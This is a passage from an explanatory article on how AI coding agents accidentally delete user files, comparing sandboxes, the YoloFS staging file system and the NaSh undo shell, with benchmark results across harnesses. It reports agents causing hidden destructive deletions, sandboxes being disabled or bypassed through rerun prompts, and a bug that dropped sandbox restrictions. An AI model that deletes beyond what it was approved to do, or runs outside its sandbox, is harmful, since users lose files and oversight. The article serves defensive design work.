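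Step 5 can remove only an empty folder, so if another process swaps in a different `build` at the last moment, that folder's contents survive. A single file doesn't have this protection, because `unlinkat` deletes whatever has that name when the call runs. The handle ensures only that the harness deletes the folder Ana approved, so it doesn't help if she approved the wrong one.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files a command can change, however the command refers to them. If Ben's agent can write only inside `/home/ben/projects/shop`, `rm -rf ../*` can't delete anything in `blog` or `thesis`, but it can still delete the 1,430 files in `shop`. If the shell has drifted to `/home/ben`, `rm -rf build` fails and the boat plans aren't deleted.

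The sandbox makes no difference for Ana because both `build` folders are in the project, where the agent needs to write. A narrower sandbox could make `installer` read-only, but then the agent couldn't work on the installer problem.

Many users also work without a sandbox. When Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses, Codex and Cursor turned one on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot left that choice to the user, and OpenCode had no sandbox. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works under WSL2 but not the older WSL1, according to Anthropic.

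Codex and Cursor can also offer to rerun a command without the sandbox if it fails inside. This is risky in cases like Ben's. The sandbox would block part of `rm -rf ../*`, and the harness might then ask him for permission to run it outside. Ben still thinks the command only empties `tmp`, so he could easily mistake the failure for a sandbox fault and agree.

Such faults are common enough to make that mistake plausible. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 reports partly to sandboxes that were too strict for legitimate work or too permissive inside their boundaries. Some blocked tests, builds or access to graphics processors, and repeated offers to run without protection led users to turn the sandbox off. Bugs can also remove a sandbox's restrictions. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in Codex 0.170.0, released on November 18, for a bug that dropped existing sandbox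 restrictions during permission updates and in child threads (conversations started from another conversation).

### Staging deletions with YoloFS

A project has to be writable, so protecting its contents requires some form of undo. Git offers one, but only for files it tracks, and an agent can delete the `.git` folder that stores the history. *The blast radius principle* suggests moving files to a recoverable location instead of deleting them. This works when the agent knows it is deleting files, but not when a script deletes them as a side effect.

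YoloFS, a Linux file system built by Zhong and colleagues, covers both. It sits between the agent's commands and the real files, and it holds back every change until the user accepts it. If Ana's agent runs `rm -rf build` in `installer`, the following happens:

1. YoloFS marks the files as absent in a map of paths, without deleting the real ones. The agent's later commands no longer find them.
2. It adds each deletion to a journal.
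3. After the command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed.
4. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to the previous snapshot, which YoloFS calls travel.
5. At the end of the session, Ana reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

The map points to separate stored copies of new or edited files. Moving between states doesn't erase the journal, so the agent can also return to a state it had abandoned.

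A snapshot can't undo the reading of a password, so some accesses need a decision before they happen. YoloFS has rules for each path that can allow access, deny it, make it read-only, or require approval for all access or only for writes. A folder inherits the rule of its nearest parent, and the user can change a rule during the session. When a request needs approval, YoloFS pauses the program, shows the path and the operation, and denies the request if nobody answers in time.

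This is especially useful against drift because, by the time a request reaches the file system, the shell has already expanded the wildcards and the operating system has resolved relative paths against the actual working directory. By default, YoloFS prompts the user before a command accesses their home directory, but not for routine work inside the project. Ben's `rm -rf ../*` should therefore trigger a prompt showing a real path in `blog` rather than `../*`.

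Zhong and colleagues tested the system with Claude Code 2.1.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They created 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly caused damage, such as a formatter that deleted documentation or a packaging command that deleted source code. In some tasks the agent could read the responsible script, while in others the code was hidden behind several scripts or in a compiled program. They also ran 112 routine file tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, and counted how often the agent needed the user.

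| Setup | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | agent reversed 8; 3 awaited review | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | damage in 10; asked in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | asked in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | damage in 10; asked in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | damage in 9; 2 commands did not run | 75% | 2.2 |

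Codex asked because the commands failed in its sandbox, and its prompt didn't reveal the hidden damage. A user could have approved every one.

With YoloFS, the real files survived in all 11 tasks. The three cases the agent failed to reverse are the most relevant to Ana. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. In the other two, the agent accepted overwritten settings as part of an installation and a repair.

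None of the tasks involved drift, but a deletion in the wrong `build` folder resembles those three. Ana's agent meant to delete a folder called `build`, so a list of deleted files in `installer/build` might look right to it. Ana would then have to catch the mistake in her final review. If the session had also deleted thousands of compiled files, she could miss the few scripts among them, and committing the changes would delete the scripts for good.

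YoloFS slows file operations only slightly. It read and wrote a large file at within 2% of the speed of Ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a test that repeatedly changed and built the Linux kernel, it matched Ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. However, it runs only on Linux and can't reverse changes on a remote server.

### Undo after the fact with NaSh

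By contrast, *NaSh* (Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shell that takes requests in ordinary language and would apply each change to the real files immediately, storing the old versions separately in what the paper calls an inverse overlay. Undoing a command would copy its old versions back, while accepting it would discard them.

Gyawali and colleagues want to postpone that decision as long as possible, because people who delegate work to a model may not notice a mistake until much later. One of their examples is a script that creates files far from the working directory. In a system that holds changes back, other programs can't see them until the user commits, and committing gives up the ability to undo. With NaSh, Ana could keep using her project normally, discover the missing scripts a week later, and restore only their folder. The old versions would take up disk space,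 so the system might have to discard the oldest ones automatically.

NaSh would also summarize every command's effects on files and block network access and interaction with other processes unless the user allowed them. The effects of network access and of interaction with other processes are harder to undo than a deletion.

Restoring one folder can conflict with later work. If the agent has since created a new `installer/build`, NaSh would have to choose which version of each file to keep. Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving files version numbers so the system can detect when a later command has changed the same file and ask the user. Conflicts between different files are harder to detect, such as when a new script works only if the folder is absent. The paper describes a design but doesn't evaluate it, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts would occur or how much disk space a week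 of undo history would need.
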